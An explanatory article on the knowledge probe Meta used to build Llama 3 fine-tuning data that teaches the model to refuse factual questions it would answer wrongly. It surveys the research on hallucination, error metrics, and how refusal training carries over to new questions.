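# Llama 3's knowledge probe: how Meta made fine-tuning data that teaches a model to answer or refuse

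## What Meta published and the terms needed to read it

Language models often answer factual questions confidently and wrongly. A developer can train a model to decline the questions it would get wrong, but must first identify them, and they differ between models. The knowledge probe is the procedure Meta used to identify them for Llama 3, its family of language models. Llama 3 writes questions from passages of its own training text, answers each one several times, and grades the answers against the passages. When its answers to a question are consistently wrong, it writes a refusal, a response saying that it does not know, and Meta trains the model on the resulting examples.

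Meta described the procedure in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), a long technical paper dated 23 July and credited to the company's Llama Team. The paper covers topics from cleaning web text to testing for weapons-related risk, and the knowledge probe is a small part of it. The models come in three sizes, 8B, 70B and 405B, named for their billions of parameters (the numbers inside a model that training adjusts, also called weights). Meta's launch post from the same day, *Introducing Llama 3.1* (2024), announced that all three were available to download.

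In the paper, "Llama 3" means the Llama 3.1 models that Meta released in July 2024, so all the results are for those models. Meta had already released 8B and 70B models called Llama 3 in April, but tests of those models are less directly relevant to the knowledge probe than later tests of Llama 3.1 models. In the chapter that contains the probe, "Llama 3" means only the 405B model unless the text says otherwise. When Meta writes that "Llama 3" graded the answers, it therefore probably means some version of the 405B model, though it does not say which.

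### Pretraining and post-training

Meta builds its models in two stages. In pretraining, the model repeatedly predicts the next token (a word or a piece of a word) in a text, and each prediction is used to adjust the weights slightly so that the actual token is more likely next time. Meta pretrained the 405B model on 15.6 trillion tokens, much of it from the web, with knowledge up to the end of 2023. About half the tokens carried general knowledge, and the rest were mathematics and reasoning, code, and text in languages other than English. Most of what the model can later recall about the world comes from this stage. After pretraining, the model can continue a text fluently, but it does not yet behave like an assistant. Given a question, it may continue with more questions.

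Meta calls all the training that follows "post-training". Meta ran it in six rounds, each with two main parts. The first is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model learns to reproduce chosen responses to prompts. The model is still trained to predict the next token, but only on the tokens of the response. Training on many questions paired with "I don't know" therefore makes the model more likely to give that answer to those questions and, to some extent, to similar ones. The second part is direct preference optimization (DPO), which uses pairs of responses to the same prompt, one preferred and one rejected, and makes the preferred response more likely relative to the other. Unlike SFT, DPO can directly mark a response as bad, so a developer could in principle use it to make a confident wrong answer less likely and a refusal more likely.

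Meta's launch post says that the vast majority of the SFT examples were synthetic data, meaning text produced by models. For many prompts, Meta sampled 10 to 30 responses from its latest model and kept the one that a second model, trained on human preferences, scored highest. So a procedure in which Llama 3 writes and grades its own training examples was not unusual for this project.

### Hallucination, factuality and two kinds of refusal

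Meta introduces the knowledge probe in a passage on factuality. It says that factuality can go beyond hallucinations but that it took a "hallucination-first approach", and it defines neither term. *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), a later paper with several authors at Meta that presents a set of hallucination tests, distinguishes the two by what the output is checked against. A model hallucinates when its output is inconsistent with its training text or the input it was given. Factuality is whether the output is true of the world, and checking this requires an authoritative source outside the model.

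Their examples show how hallucination differs from factual error. Suppose a model's training text ends in September 2023, and a user asks in late 2024 where the latest Summer Olympics took place. The answer "Tokyo" is false, since Paris had hosted the Games by then, but it is not a hallucination because it agrees with the training text. If a user instead supplies a document that places the Games in Cape Town and asks where the document says they took place, a model that answers "Paris" has hallucinated because it contradicted its input, even though Paris did host the Games. If a user asks about a Hong Kong bookshop that does not exist and the model describes its collection of novels, nothing supports the description. The knowledge probe targets this last kind of error, in which a model fills a gap in what it can recall with something plausible.

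*HalluLens* appeared nine months after the Llama 3 paper, so its definition may not be what the Llama Team had in mind, but it fits the procedure well. The probe checks answers only against a passage of training text, so an answer that repeats a mistake in the passage will pass. Meta acknowledges that pretraining data is not always correct or consistent, and says it also collected a limited set of labelled factuality data on sensitive topics where false or contradictory statements are common.

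Bang and colleagues point out that a model that refuses to answer when uncertain avoids hallucinating but gains no factual knowledge.

"Refusal" has two senses. Most public discussion of refusals concerns safety refusals, where a model declines a request because it is harmful. In the knowledge probe, a model refuses because it does not have the answer. The phrase "false refusal" is used in both settings. In *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* it means declining a harmless prompt as if it were dangerous, and Meta's example of a prompt that might cause this is a question about how to "steal the spotlight" from a friend. In *HalluLens* it means declining, for lack of knowledge, a question whose answer is in Wikipedia and so presumably in the model's training text.

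Neither of these is quite over-refusal, which is refusing a question the model would have answered correctly. A model can be unable to recall a fact that appears in its training text. Meta wanted to teach the model to decline in that case, but *HalluLens* would count this as a false refusal.

### The six steps

Meta sets out the procedure as a numbered list. In plain words:

1. Take a snippet, that is, a passage, from the pretraining data.
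2. Prompt Llama 3 to write a factual question about the snippet.
3. Sample responses to the question from Llama 3.
4. Score the correctness of the responses, with the snippet as reference and Llama 3 as judge.
5. Score their informativeness, again with Llama 3 as judge.
6. Have Llama 3 write a refusal where the responses are consistently informative and incorrect.

A judge is a language model prompted to grade an answer. Meta does not define informativeness, but a response is usually considered informative if it commits to an answer, as "Lisbon" does and "I'm not certain" does not. Meta also does not say outright that the responses in step 3 are closed-book, meaning that the model answers without seeing the snippet. But the procedure makes little sense otherwise, since it would test reading comprehension rather than knowledge.

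The fine-tuning data is meant to encourage the model to answer only the questions it has knowledge about. This follows the principle that post-training should teach a model to "know what it knows" rather than add knowledge. In this literature, "know" is shorthand for being able to answer reliably, and a model's knowledge boundary is the line between the questions it can answer reliably and those it cannot.

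The six steps and the remarks around them fill less than a page. Meta does not give the prompts for any step, the number of snippets, questions or refusals, or a comparison of models trained with and without this data. Other parts of the same chapter are more detailed. On code, Meta reports over 2.7 million synthetic examples and says that in one pipeline the model at first got about 20% of the solutions wrong and then corrected them. On long documents, it reports that a 0.1% share of long-context data worked best in its experiments. The benchmarks Meta lists for its post-trained models include tests of general knowledge, but none measures whether a model declines factual questions it cannot answer.

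Readers therefore have to rely largely on measurements by other people, who do not all count errors in the same way, to judge whether this kind of training works.

### Counting wrong answers

Given a factual question with a single right answer, a model can answer correctly, answer wrongly, or refuse. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) gives definitions that many later evaluations resemble. Its benchmark, SimpleQA, has 4,326 short questions. A response is correct if it contains the whole reference answer and contradicts no part of it. It is incorrect if it contradicts the reference answer in any way, even with a hedge, so a model gets no credit if it names the right footballer but says it thinks, without being sure, that another man also scored. Everything else is "not attempted", a category slightly wider than refusal because it includes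 responses that tell the user to look the answer up.

Write c for the number of correct answers, w for wrong ones and r for refusals. Two error rates are in common use:

- wrong answers as a share of all questions, w / (c + w + r)
- wrong answers as a share of attempted questions, w / (c + w)

A hypothetical model that gets 20 of 100 questions right, gets 30 wrong and refuses 50 has an error rate of 30% by the first measure and 60% by the second. A reader who found 30% in one paper and 60% in another might well conclude that one model errs twice as often as the other, when both papers could be describing the same model.

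The first rate equals the second multiplied by the share of questions attempted, so a model can lower the first rate just by refusing more questions, no matter which ones. The table adds two more invented models to show this. All three would get 40 of the 100 questions right if they had to answer every one.

| Invented model | Correct | Wrong | Refused | Wrong, of all | Wrong, of attempted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
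| Never refuses | 40 | 60 | 0 | 60% | 60% |
| Refuses half the questions at random | 20 | 30 | 50 | 30% | 60% |
| Refuses mostly where it would be wrong | 35 | 15 | 50 | 15% | 30% |

The second model has halved its errors by the first measure, even though its refusals don't depend on whether it could have answered correctly. Only the error rate among attempted questions shows this. But a model could score 0% on that measure by refusing 99 questions and correctly answering the easiest one, so neither rate means much without the refusal rate.

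Counting errors as a share of attempted questions instead of all questions can reverse the ranking of two models. Wei and colleagues found that Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku answered 19.6% of all questions incorrectly, and OpenAI's GPT-4o 60.8%. But Haiku attempted only about a quarter of the questions, while GPT-4o attempted nearly all of them. Of the questions they attempted, Haiku got about 79% wrong and GPT-4o about 61%.

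*HalluLens* reports the share of attempted questions answered wrongly and calls it the hallucination rate. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of 6,000 questions from the evaluation company Artificial Analysis, uses the same name for a third quantity. It divides the wrong answers by all the questions that the model did not get fully right, including refusals. For the invented model with 20 right, 30 wrong and 50 refused, the rate is 30 out of 80, or 37.5%. *AA-Omniscience* also tells each model beforehand that abstaining is better than giving a wrong answer, whereas *HalluLens* only asks the question. Such an instruction is likely to change how often a model refuses, so even two rates with the same denominator may not be comparable.

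How often a model should refuse depends on how bad a wrong answer is. Wei and colleagues suggest a score in which a correct answer earns 1 point, a refusal earns 0 and a wrong answer loses p points. Answering then raises a model's expected score only if its probability of being right is greater than p / (1 + p). With p = 1, the value Jackson and colleagues use, the model should answer whenever it is more likely to be right than wrong. With p = 9, it should answer only when that probability is above 90%. Plain accuracy sets p to zero, so guessing raises the expected score whenever the model has any chance of being right. The meaning of "reliably" in the definition of the knowledge boundary therefore depends on a threshold that the definition doesn't state.

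None of these rates measures over-refusal, because the three counts do not include what a model would have said to the questions it declined. *Can LLMs Refuse Questions They Do Not Know?* (2025) describes a second pass in which the prompt forces the model to answer the questions it refused the first time. Of the two invented models that refuse 50 questions each, the one that refuses at random would get 20 of its 50 right on a second pass, and the one that refuses mostly where it would be wrong would get 5.

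## Why the training data should follow what the model already knows

Meta cites two papers for its principle that post-training should teach a model to "know what it knows" rather than add knowledge. One measures how teaching a model new facts through fine-tuning affects what it already knows. The other, from 2020, describes an attempt to make a chatbot sound confident only when it is likely to be right. Both used models weaker than Llama 3 405B, and neither tested the six-step procedure, although one experiment in the first paper comes close.

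### The imitation argument

Gekhman, Yona and colleagues tested a conjecture that had circulated for some years in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (2024). They credit sources including a 2021 forum post by Leo Gao, "Behavior cloning is miscalibrated", and a 2023 talk at Berkeley by the researcher John Schulman. Behavior cloning means training a model to imitate examples of what someone else did, and SFT is a form of it.

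Suppose a fine-tuning set contains the question "Where is Benedict located?" with the correct answer, "Hubbard County", but the model has no such fact stored. SFT still makes that answer more probable, and the weights can change in two ways to do this. The model can store the fact about Benedict, which helps with that question and few others. Or it can become more likely to name a plausible county whenever a question asks for a place, even if nothing in its weights points to a particular one, which also affects how it answers other questions. Across thousands of such examples, the facts differ, but a definite answer always follows the question, whether or not the model has any basis for it. Training a model only on true answers can therefore teach it to make things up.

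Conversely, if an annotator writes "I don't know" in reply to a question the model could have answered, training on that example teaches the model to withhold information it has learned. The best response to a question therefore depends on what that particular model has learned, so the knowledge probe has Llama 3 answer the questions first.

The argument doesn't establish how large either change will be. A model might learn the new facts with no noticeable effect on anything else.

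### What happens when a model learns facts it did not have

Gekhman and colleagues measured this with PaLM 2-S, the middle of five sizes of Google's 2023 model PaLM 2, before it had any instruction training. Their questions came from EntityQuestions, a dataset built from Wikidata facts that link a subject to an object, such as a person to a birthplace or an organisation to its founder. Each question has a short answer, which the model had to give without looking anything up.

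They first had to establish which facts the model knew. For each question they wrote ten prompts, each with a different random set of four worked examples in front of the question. With each prompt they took one greedy answer, for which the model always picks its most probable next token, and 16 sampled answers, for which it picks tokens partly at random. That makes 170 answers per question, and more than 15 million for the dataset. The results put each question into one of four classes:

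| Class | 10 greedy answers | 160 sampled answers | Share of questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| HighlyKnown | All correct | Not considered | 24% |
| MaybeKnown | Some correct | Not considered | 23% |
| WeaklyKnown | None correct | At least one correct | 17% |
| Unknown | None correct | None correct | 36% |

This definition of knowing is generous, since one correct answer in 170 keeps a question out of the Unknown class. But the grading was strict, because an answer counted only if it matched the reference exactly. When Gekhman and colleagues checked 100 answers that had failed this test, they found that 10 were paraphrases or answers at a different level of detail. The Unknown label was still reliable, since the model got at most 3.2% of the Unknown test questions right after training, whatever data they trained it on.

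They then fine-tuned the model for 50 epochs (passes through the set) on sets of 6,142 questions with varying shares of Unknown ones. No subject or object appeared in both the training and the test questions, so the model could not learn the test answers during fine-tuning. If its test accuracy fell, it had become worse at giving answers it already had.

The model learned the Unknown examples much more slowly than the Known ones (the other three classes combined). Its accuracy on held-out questions peaked after 5 to 10 epochs, when it had fitted most of the Known examples but only a small fraction of the Unknown ones. At that point, removing the Unknown examples from the training set made hardly any difference. By epoch 50 the model had fitted all the examples, and the sets with Unknown examples gave clearly worse results than the same sets without them.

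Gekhman and colleagues summarised the relationship with a linear regression over all their training runs:

accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3 × (Known examples fitted / set size) − 8.3 × (Unknown examples fitted / set size)

If half the set is Unknown and the model fits all of that half, the formula predicts a drop in accuracy of about 4 percentage points. The formula accounts for 86% of the variation in accuracy. On questions about seven relations that never appeared in fine-tuning, the effect was also negative but less than half as large (−3.0 instead of −8.3). Learning where one obscure place is can therefore make the model slightly worse at saying who founded some company, as the imitation argument predicts.

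The damage is clearest in the runs where every training question came from a single class. The table gives accuracy in percent at the best epoch and after all 50 epochs.

| Class of training questions | All test questions, best epoch | All test questions, epoch 50 | HighlyKnown test questions, best epoch | HighlyKnown test questions, epoch 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HighlyKnown | 40.5 | 40.0 | 98.7 | 98.4 |
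| MaybeKnown | 43.6 | 43.2 | 98.4 | 97.5 |
| WeaklyKnown | 39.2 | 35.4 | 95.0 | 73.5 |
| Unknown | 37.5 | 25.8 | 95.6 | 55.8 |

After 50 epochs of fine-tuning on Unknown facts alone, the model failed on 44% of the test questions that it had previously answered correctly on every greedy attempt. Gekhman and colleagues call these failures hallucinations with respect to pre-existing knowledge. They acknowledge that the model may have forgotten some of the answers, and their experiment doesn't distinguish forgetting from hallucination.

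The practical case against adding knowledge is weaker than the last row suggests, because a developer who stops training at the best epoch avoids most of the loss. But a general assistant like Llama 3 is trained on many tasks at once, each with its own best stopping point, and Gekhman and colleagues point out that early stopping may work less well in that situation.

In the MaybeKnown row, training on facts the model got right only some of the time gave the best overall result, with almost no loss on the facts it knew best. This is perhaps the most surprising row, since one might expect a model to learn most from the facts it is surest of. The result suggests that a procedure like Meta's would do well to keep questions with mixed results as ordinary examples with correct answers.

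In the experiment closest to Meta's procedure, half the training questions were Unknown, and Gekhman and colleagues replaced the answers to those with "I don't know". When trained on the original answers, the model attempted every test question and got 43.0% right at its best epoch and 38.8% after 50 epochs. With the refusals, it attempted 58.7% of the questions at its best epoch and got 61.8% of those right. Its accuracy on the questions it attempted was still 61.8% after 50 epochs, so the refusals also seem to have prevented the decline from longer training. At the best epoch, the refusals reduced wrong answers from 57% of all questions to about 22%, but they also reduced correct answers from 43% to about 36%.

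These findings come from experiments on one model, now three years old, using questions with answers of a few words. Gekhman and colleagues say that running so many long experiments on several models would have been too expensive. They cite other studies that point the same way with different methods, including one in which models fine-tuned on well-known facts were more accurate afterwards than models fine-tuned on obscure ones. In a later version of their paper, they also say that Llama 3's developers applied these findings. This suggests that the work influenced Llama 3, but it doesn't show that the resulting data helped.

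### Matching stated confidence to accuracy

The other paper Meta cites concerns the "know what it knows" half of the principle. In *Reducing conversational agents' overconfidence through linguistic calibration*, Mielke, Szlam and colleagues (2020) studied BlenderBot, a 2.7-billion-parameter chatbot from Facebook AI Research. They asked it trivia questions from the TriviaQA dataset and had people label each answer for correctness and how confident it sounded. BlenderBot got under 5% of the questions right but sounded confident in more than a quarter of its answers. Only 13.7% of those confident answers were correct.

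Their remedy changed how confidently BlenderBot worded its answers and left the content mostly alone. They first trained a small classifier, called a calibrator, on 50,000 questions and BlenderBot's answers to them. It uses BlenderBot's internal activations to estimate the probability that an answer is correct, without access to the correct answer. They then fine-tuned BlenderBot to reword an answer with more or less confidence, depending on a control token in its input, while keeping the content. The combined system worded an answer confidently if the calibrator's estimate was above 0.375, and otherwise hedged. When asked what kind of animal a frogmouth is, the original BlenderBot said without hedging that it was a kind of amphisbaenian, a legless reptile. The adjusted version said it wasn't sure but thought it was a freshwater fish. Both were wrong, since a frogmouth is a bird, but the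 second answer was less misleading.

After the adjustment, the share of the chatbot's confident answers that were correct rose from 13.7% to 38.9%, while its overall accuracy barely changed (4.8% before, 5.1% after). Most of the gain came from sounding confident far less often. Of 3,793 test questions, the original chatbot answered 1,062 confidently and the adjusted one answered 72. The number of confident correct answers fell from about 145 to 28.

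Mielke and colleagues used a separate classifier to estimate whether BlenderBot's answers were correct, and did not train the chatbot itself to refuse. They suggested that later work could retrain the model to build in this calibration. The knowledge probe can be seen as an attempt to do this, though it teaches the model to refuse rather than hedge.

BlenderBot is too weak for its error rates to be much of a guide to current models, but a side result is more useful. A calibrator that used only BlenderBot's representation of the question did almost as well as the full one. So did BERT, an unrelated language model that Mielke and colleagues trained on the same task. BlenderBot's errors were therefore largely predictable from the question. Refusal training depends on something like this, because a model has to decline a question before it has produced an answer. But if an unrelated model can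 make the same prediction, some of the signal must come from the type of question (BlenderBot did badly on those beginning with "who" or "which"). A model that learned only to refuse certain types of question would refuse many that it could answer.

### Why refusals may carry over to new questions

Meta can probe only a limited number of questions, and users will ask others, so a refusal in the training data is of little use if it affects only the question it answers. *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate* (Kang, Wallace and colleagues, 2024) offers an explanation of why a model might extend refusals to new questions.

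They start with the fine-tuning questions that the pretrained model cannot answer, which they call unfamiliar. Learning each of these answers separately is slow, as Gekhman and colleagues found. But the model can reduce its average loss on them by learning what sort of response they usually have. If it had to give the same probability distribution P over responses to every unfamiliar question, the best choice would be the P that minimises

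Σ L(P, sᵢ)

where sᵢ is the target response to unfamiliar question i and L is the training loss. For SFT, this P is just the mix of responses found among the unfamiliar examples. Kang and colleagues call it an intelligent "blind guess". Their hypothesis is that the model learns this guess during fine-tuning and falls back on it when it later meets another unfamiliar question.

If the unfamiliar examples all have true answers, the model's blind guess will be one of a range of plausible-looking answers. This is a more exact form of the imitation argument. If they all have "I don't know" as the answer instead, the blind guess will be "I don't know", and the model can fit every one of them without memorising anything. That may also explain why the refusals in Gekhman and colleagues' experiment prevented the slow damage from long training.

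Kang and colleagues tested the hypothesis on Llama 2 7B, a Meta model from 2023. In one test, they fine-tuned two versions of the model on multiple-choice questions with options A to D. In the first version's training data, the correct letters were evenly spread. In the second's, the answers to unfamiliar questions, but not familiar ones, were always B or C. Both versions favoured the correct letter on familiar test questions. As the questions became less familiar, the first version's predictions drifted towards an even spread over all four letters, and the second's towards half B and half C.

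The TriviaQA test is closer to the knowledge probe. Kang and colleagues scored how unfamiliar each question was by sampling 12 answers from the pretrained model and counting the wrong ones. They then trained three models, the first on the true answer to every question. The second model's training data had "I don't know" in place of the answers to unfamiliar questions. The third's had "I don't know" equally often, but on questions chosen without regard to familiarity. On unfamiliar test questions, the first model mostly gave wrong answers and the second increasingly refused. The third refused familiar and unfamiliar questions at about the same rate. So to teach a model to refuse selectively, the training data has to attach refusals to questions that this particular model cannot answer, rather than just include enough of them.

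The same pattern appeared with reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its own responses. Kang and colleagues gave the model 2 points for a correct answer and took away 3 for a wrong one. The model guessed on unfamiliar questions when refusing also lost it 3 points, but refused to answer them when refusing scored zero. Under the second scheme, answering scores better than refusing on average only if the answer has more than a 60% chance of being right. In SFT on a set of refusals, the developer sets this threshold indirectly by choosing which questions get a refusal.

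Kang and colleagues say that their account covers questions that are entirely unfamiliar to the model, and that many real questions are partly familiar. Their test questions also came from the same dataset as their training questions. A model that learns to refuse obscure trivia may not refuse obscure questions about law or medicine.

### Errors that look like recall from the inside

The blind-guess account requires the questions a model cannot answer to share some internal feature that cues the model to fall back on its guess. Cheang, Chan and colleagues found in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (October 2025) that many wrong answers lack such a cue. Most of their results are for Meta's 8B model from April 2024, not a Llama 3.1 model.

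Cheang and colleagues distinguish two kinds of hallucination. In an unassociated hallucination, the model gives an answer that has no connection to the subject in its weights. For example, it may complete a sentence about where an obscure person was born with a city it doesn't link to that person. In an associated hallucination, the model has a strong link between the subject and the wrong answer. It may complete a sentence about Barack Obama's birthplace with "Chicago" because his name occurs near Chicago so often, though he was born in Honolulu. The model produces an associated hallucination in much the same way as it produces a true fact.

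To sort errors into the two kinds, they blocked the model's later computations from using the tokens of the person's name and measured how much its predictions changed. If the change was larger than the average for correct answers, they called the error associated. They tested 12,293 prompts asking for a person's father, mother, spouse or date of birth. The model completed 3,506 correctly and made 1,406 associated errors and 7,381 unassociated errors.

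A classifier using the model's internal activations could tell unassociated errors from correct answers with a score of 0.93, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. For associated errors, the best score was 0.69. Checking whether five sampled answers agreed scored 0.84 for unassociated errors and 0.62 for associated ones. Cheang and colleagues conclude that internal states mainly reflect whether a model is recalling something, and are a much weaker guide to whether what it recalls is true.

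The knowledge probe can still find associated errors because its judge compares each answer with the snippet, whereas the detection methods in the paper had no correct answer to compare with. If Llama 3 answered "Chicago" every time and the answer in the snippet was Honolulu, the judge should mark all the answers wrong, and the question would get a refusal.

The difficulty comes after training, when the model has to apply what it learned to new questions. Cheang and colleagues trained the 8B model on 1,000 unassociated errors, with refusals as the targets, and 1,000 unchanged correct answers. It then refused 82% of the new questions that had led to unassociated errors, 28% of those that had led to associated errors, and 29.5% of those it had previously answered correctly. The last two rates are nearly the same, so the model's refusals did not separate associated errors from correct answers.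 Training on associated errors instead hardly helped, as the model then refused 33% of the new questions that had led to associated errors and 23.5% of those that had led to unassociated ones.

This limits refusal training more when associated errors are common. They made up 16% of all errors in the full set, but were more common for famous people, who are presumably also the people users ask about most. In the most popular of three groups, measured by Wikipedia page views, 52% of answers were correct, 14% were associated errors and 34% were unassociated errors. If the refusal rates from the first training run hold within this group, which Cheang and colleagues did not test, the model would go from answering 52 of 100 questions correctly and 48 wrongly to answering roughly 37 correctly and 16 wrongly. Wrong answers would fall from 48% to about 31% of attempted questions, but the model would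 also refuse 15 questions it had previously answered correctly. About 10 of the 16 remaining errors would be associated ones.

This experiment updated only a small set of added weights, for one epoch on 2,000 examples. It also kept the two kinds of error apart, whereas the knowledge probe would collect both. Nobody has published the same test on a model the size of Llama 3 405B, which has presumably stored more facts and may have fewer misleading links. Still, the results give a reason to expect refusals to carry over well for obscure subjects and poorly for common misconceptions about famous ones. They also suggest a gap in Kang and colleagues' evidence, because the familiarity score used there counts wrong answers of either kind. An average over unfamiliar questions could look good even if the model kept repeating its associated errors.

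### Training on what is true or on what the model believes

Meta checks the model's answers against a text. A developer who wants the training data to match what the model already knows could instead keep whatever the model itself treats as true. *The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning* (2025), by researchers at the University of Washington and elsewhere, compares these two options for longer responses, such as biographies, plot summaries and definitions of medical terms.

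The researchers varied the source of the training text and how they filtered it. The text came either from Wikipedia or from the model itself, which they sampled ten times per subject. They split the text into single claims. One filter kept the claims that the Wikipedia article supported. The other used a simple classifier that predicts from the model's internal activations whether a claim is true. The researchers treat this prediction as a measure of what the model believes. If no claim survived the filter, the training response became a refusal. They kept the amount of text equal across conditions because shorter responses tend to contain fewer errors.

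They used three models with about 7 billion parameters each. The table shows the percentage of claims in new biographies that Wikipedia supported.

| Training text | Mistral 7B | Gemma 7B | Llama 2 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 29.6 | 25.5 | 31.6 |
| Wikipedia's | 54.9 | 36.2 | 32.9 |
| Wikipedia's, filtered by belief | 66.9 | 42.6 | No claims survived |
| The model's own, filtered by Wikipedia | 69.5 | 57.8 | 60.5 |
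| The model's own, filtered by belief | 76.6 | 62.1 | 65.9 |

The second and fourth rows are the most relevant to Meta's principle. In both, the training claims are true according to Wikipedia, but in the fourth row the model had also produced them unaided. That difference added between 4 and 33 percentage points across the three models and three subjects. This extends Gekhman and colleagues' result to long answers and to models from other companies. Switching from the Wikipedia filter to the belief filter then added at most 8 points, and almost nothing for one model's plot summaries.

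The knowledge probe resembles the fourth row, since Llama 3 supplies the answers, which are then checked against a text. On this evidence, Meta's use of the model's own answers matters more than what it checks them against, and a filter based on belief might have done slightly better. That filter also needs outside information, because the researchers trained the classifier on claims about up to 250 other subjects, labelled by comparison with Wikipedia. The gains came with more refusals. Mistral 7B declined 1.2% of biography requests before training and 29.3% after training on its own text filtered by belief.

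A filter based on internal activations works well, even though Cheang and colleagues found that those activations carry little information about whether a claim is true. These results could both hold if the filter picks out claims that the model recalls strongly. Training on such claims would not push the model to assert things it has no basis for, even if a few of them are false. But the filter would then tend to let associated errors through, and training would reinforce them. Checking claims against a text can catch those errors if the text is right.

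## Steps 1 to 3: from a pretraining snippet to a set of sampled answers

In the knowledge probe, the text that Llama 3's answers have to match is a snippet of its own pretraining data. Suppose the snippet is this invented passage: "The Harlow Street footbridge opened in 1931. Ada Marsh designed it, and the town repainted it green last spring." The first three steps might then go like this:

| Step | What Llama 3 is given | Result |
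|---|---|---|
| 1. Take a snippet | Nothing yet | The passage about the footbridge |
| 2. Write a question | The passage and an instruction | "Who designed the Harlow Street footbridge?" |
| 3. Sample responses | The question alone | "Ada Marsh", "Thomas Reed", "Ada Marsh", "I'm not sure" |

Meta doesn't mention a separate answer key in its list. Step 2 produces only a question, and step 4 uses the original passage as the reference for grading.

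### Why the snippet has to be absent at step 3

Meta says that the probe relies on Llama 3's "in-context abilities", which most naturally means its ability to use text in its prompt. If the passage stayed in the prompt at step 3, Llama 3 would only have to find the words "Ada Marsh designed it". It would get nearly every question right, and the probe would identify almost no questions that the model should refuse.

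In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022) asked the GPT-Neo models, an openly available family with up to 20 billion parameters, factual questions with and without the 300 words of Wikipedia around the answer. The passage raised accuracy greatly, most of all for facts that were rare in the training data. With the passage, both the models and people did best on the rare facts. Kandpal and colleagues suggest that this is because questions about obscure subjects tend to be simpler and the articles about them shorter. A model can therefore be quite dependable when it reads about a subject it can recall almost nothing about, so Llama 3 can plausibly write and grade questions that it cannot answer from memory.

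The probe has to ask its questions without any of the snippet, because users mostly ask without such text, and even a snippet with the answer deleted could help the model. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, gave 13 models the opening of a Wikipedia article, cut off just before a particular fact, and had them supply the fact. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 did so for 95–98% of 2,150 facts, but they failed on 26–34% when they had to answer questions about those facts without the article text and without reasoning first. Some of that gap comes from the scoring, because a model passed the article test if it succeeded at either of two tasks, but passed the question test only if it got all four questions about the fact right. Still, the results suggest that text on the right subject can help a model recall a fact even when the text does not contain it.

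### Why Meta would draw questions from pretraining text

A snippet supplies a reference answer without human labelling, whereas questions collected from people need someone to write and check the answers. The snippet is also an external standard for checking the model's answers. In its work on code, Meta found that training the 405B model on its own output did not help and could even make it worse. Meta fixed this by running the generated programs and using the results as a "source of truth". Factual answers can't be run, but Llama 3 can compare them with the snippet.

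Pretraining text also covers far more subjects than a set of questions written by annotators could. Meta sorted its web data by the kind of information it contained and reduced categories that are too common on the web, such as arts and entertainment. But sampling evenly from the whole mix would be wasteful, since 17% of the tokens are code and 25% are mathematics and reasoning. Meta says it aimed to match the model's output to "subsets of factual data" in the pretraining data, which suggests that it selected snippets. It doesn't disclose which sources it used, how long the snippets were or how many it took.

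Llama 3 has already trained on the text, so if the question is sound, a wrong answer means that the model failed to learn or recall something in its training data. But this also means that the probe includes no questions about events after 2023 or things that do not exist. Llama 3 can learn to refuse those questions only if refusal carries over from questions about its training text.

### Seeing a fact is not the same as learning it

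The probe produces refusals only because Llama 3 can't recall everything it trained on. Kandpal and colleagues found that older models often failed to recall facts that appeared in few training documents. For each question, they counted the training documents that mention both its subject and its answer, such as Dante and Florence for a question about Dante's birthplace. BLOOM-176B, a large open model from 2022, got 25% of TriviaQA questions right when there were about ten such documents and more than 55% when there were about 10,000. The count is rough, because only a third of the 300 documents checked by hand contained enough information to answer the question. Ten documents may therefore include only three or four that state the fact.

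Rare facts might be harder for some other reason, so Kandpal and colleagues also ran an experiment. They trained a 4.8-billion-parameter model on a large collection of web text, deleted all the relevant documents for a sample of questions, and trained a new model on what was left. Accuracy fell sharply on questions that originally had many relevant documents. Both models did badly on questions that had only a few. This is good evidence that repetition causes learning, and that a handful of mentions did little for a model of that size.

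Web-scale training text follows a steep power law, in which most knowledge appears infrequently, according to *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia, 2026). In a random draw of snippets, a fact stated in 10,000 documents is 1,000 times as likely to come up as one stated in ten. The draw would therefore favour the facts that Llama 3 is most likely to know, although there are far more rare facts to draw from. A developer can correct for this. For example, *Lost in Diffusion* (2026), which tests a newer type of language model for hallucinations, groups Wikipedia pages by how central they are in the encyclopedia's network of pages and balances well-known subjects against obscure ones. Meta doesn't say whether it did anything similar.

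Calderon and colleagues offer a different explanation for why rare facts are difficult, which is that a frontier model has stored most of them but often can't retrieve them from a bare question. They compared facts from the most and least viewed fifths of their Wikipedia pages. Given the preceding article text, Gemini 3 Pro could complete 99.5% of the popular facts and 94.5% of the rare ones. It could also answer questions about 84.6% of the popular facts it could complete, but only 63.3% of the rare ones. Smaller models lack many of the facts. The largest Gemma 3 model, with 27 billion parameters, failed the article test on 23% of them, and the smallest, with 1 billion, failed on 85%. None of the 13 models was a Llama, so it is unclear where Llama 3 405B would fall.

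The probe can't distinguish a fact that Llama 3 never stored from one that it stored but can't retrieve, since both produce wrong answers at step 3. In either case, a refusal is better than a wrong answer for a user who asks the bare question. But Calderon and colleagues found that when models built for reasoning could reason before answering, they recovered 40–65% of the stored facts they had otherwise missed. Llama 3.1 models weren't built for reasoning, though a prompt can ask them to work through a question first. If Meta's prompt at step 3 required an immediate answer, some refusals may be for facts that Llama 3 could have retrieved with a little more computation.

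### How generated questions go wrong

A question written from a passage may not work without it. The table shows some invented failures for the footbridge passage.

| Question | Fault | What might happen at step 3 |
|---|---|---|
| "According to the author, when did the bridge open?" | It makes sense only beside the passage | Llama 3 gives the opening year of another bridge |
| "Who worked on the Harlow Street footbridge?" | It has several right answers | Llama 3 correctly names the builder, who is not in the passage |
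| "What colour is the Harlow Street footbridge?" | The answer changes over time | Llama 3 gives the colour from a page written in another year |
| "Did the Harlow Street footbridge open before 1950?" | It is easy to guess | Llama 3 answers correctly without knowing |

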